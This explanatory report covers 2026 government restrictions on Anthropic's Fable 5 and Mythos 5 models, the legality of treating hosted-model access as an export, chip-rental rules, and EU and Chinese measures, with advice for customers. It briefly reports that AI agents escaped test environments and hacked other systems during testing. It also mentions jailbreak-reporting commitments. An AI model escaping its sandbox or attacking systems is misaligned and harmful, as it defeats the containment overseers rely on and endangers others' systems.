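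Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, compared the order with American controls on encryption in the 1990s. Stokel-Walker (2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*) explains that the government then treated encryption products as munitions. Americans could use products at home that companies could not freely share abroad, until the Clinton administration loosened many of the rules later in the decade. Swire thinks blocking allies' banks and power companies from the best defensive tools also harms American security.

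The comparison works well for the harm to defenders but less well for enforcement. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could pass it on, as people can with open weights. Fable's users never had a copy of the model, so the government could cut them all off in an evening by writing to one company.

Swire also believes that officials really wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models, and used export law because it was available. That is hard to prove, but Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). An export official would not normally need to approve a product for sale at home.

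### What Anthropic did to get the models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

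Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also produces more false positives. If the weaker models really could do the same work, programmers had to deal with those extra false positives in return for almost no extra protection against attackers.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick gave three conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

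Anthropic's own promises are more detailed. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them see its reports on misuse before it publishes them. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work on a voluntary industry standard. It opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting Fable jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

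Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so much of this extends that work. The commitment on future models matters most. Officials did not object to Fable 5 before its release but stopped it three days later. If they test the next model earlier and tell Anthropic what worries them, customers are less likely to lose access to it after building on it.

Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asks for a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him, and whether he had tested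 them all against the same standard. An official had told Axios that the administration saw no threat in other models because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. Under the same regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

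It is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and that the department decided in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department might reply that access makes distillation possible. But the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from one.

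The regulation Lutnick cited is also narrower than his order. It concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal basis plausible. It distinguishes three things the department might control. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled products, such as hacking tools. Controlling all access is the hardest to justify. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. This suggests that House members thought existing law did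 not cover it.

A user sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and few companies will want to test the question while customers are waiting and criminal penalties are possible.

Published weights are harder for the government to restrict, because the export rules exempt widely published software. The one American control written for model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, also exempted them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

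### A voluntary test before release

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

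Federal agencies finished Trump's AI framework in August, but the White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. It does not restrict open models after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist says the framework was never the right tool for the Chinese open models Kimi K3 or Qwen.

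American companies can refuse to take part in the scheme, but after Fable they have to consider that they could lose a product overnight. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the executive order's process. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the best process.

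The executive order also has provisions that would help defenders. It directs agencies to make defensive tools and, where appropriate, covered models easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is one of the few parts of the order that also applies to open weights, because prosecutors can bring these cases whichever model the person used.

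### Renting chips from abroad

The government can also try to limit the computing power that foreign developers use. American rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals.

Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting a little in each.

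The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to start renting its existing machines to a Chinese developer above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to many users, so a Chinese company could still rent enough for about 11 such installations. Training a new frontier model takes far more chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The rule could slow future Chinese models, but it doesn't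 affect the ones people have already downloaded, which a hacker could run on eight rented chips, far below the limit.

The legal question is similar to the one about Fable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously told companies its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

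### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A European customer could therefore lose access to an American model because of a decision in either Washington or Brussels.

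The Commission's powers come from a published law that applies to every provider, so they are much closer to what Anthropic and the security experts asked for than Lutnick's letter was. They may be slower to use, though. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

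For open weights, the Commission can put pressure only on the developer and on companies that offer the model in Europe.

In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack government networks or critical infrastructure, or threaten military targets. The ban might also limit the use of leading language models abroad. Ding and Anderson quote Charles Li, chief analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, who says that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets.

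China's proposal could affect open models more than anything the United States has done, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. The American framework excludes open models, but a Chinese ban could stop developers in China from publishing model weights. The ban's scope would depend on what officials count as a tool that can attack infrastructure. Because hacking skill is dual use, a broad interpretation could cover most of the best general models.

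| Measure | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on published weights | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licence letter | Can stop an American company's model within hours | Cannot recall copies; the rules exempt widely published software | Withdrawn for Fable and Mythos, but the government may reimpose it |
| American testing framework | Government may see a closed model before release | None | In use, voluntary and unpublished |
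| American chip rule | Makes it harder for Chinese companies to train models or serve many users | Slows new models; no effect on existing copies | In force, open for comment |
| EU AI Act | Commission can restrict sale in the EU and fine the provider | Commission can act against the developer, but not against private copies | In force |
| Chinese export ban | Could limit use abroad | Could prevent publication | Draft |
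| Laws against hacking | Punish the user | Punish the user | In force |

### What a customer should check

Customers need to know which countries have power over their supplier. The engineer's company may buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but switching between them would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had withdrawn the models everywhere. Anthropic then restored access on its own services first, so customers of those cloud services had to wait longer. A company in Paris that rents an American model from a French reseller has the same problem. If it switches to a Chinese company's hosted service, it is exposed to Beijing's decisions instead.

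Some companies use a model without knowing it. A hospital's software for summarising patients' notes, for example, might send them to Fable in the background. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), recommends listing every tool that can call a restricted model, directly or through a supplier. Companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model have particular reason to be careful, since they can come to depend on it without anyone deciding to.

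It would also help the company to know which of its users an order might exclude. Suppose the engineer works in Chicago with two colleagues on temporary work visas. The June order would have let her use Fable but barred her colleagues, even through an automated tool that passed their requests to the model. All three would have lost access, however, because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Providers now check the identity of many users for their trusted-access programmes, so they might be able to enforce a future order person by person, which could leave only some members of a team able to do their work.

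Most of Fable's users could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. But Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may first have to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any requirement to test a new model before using it. If a bank needs three weeks to approve a model, the shutdown would have ended before it could switch. The bank can avoid this delay by approving a second model in advance, preferably from a company in another country, and running its usual tests on both.

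The Glasswing partners had no comparable replacement for Mythos. A company in that position can save the model's findings as they come in and train its staff to check them, so that repairs can continue without the model. If the company switches to an open-weight model on its own machines, it should still check that the law lets it keep using that model, and that it can manage if the developer stops publishing new versions.
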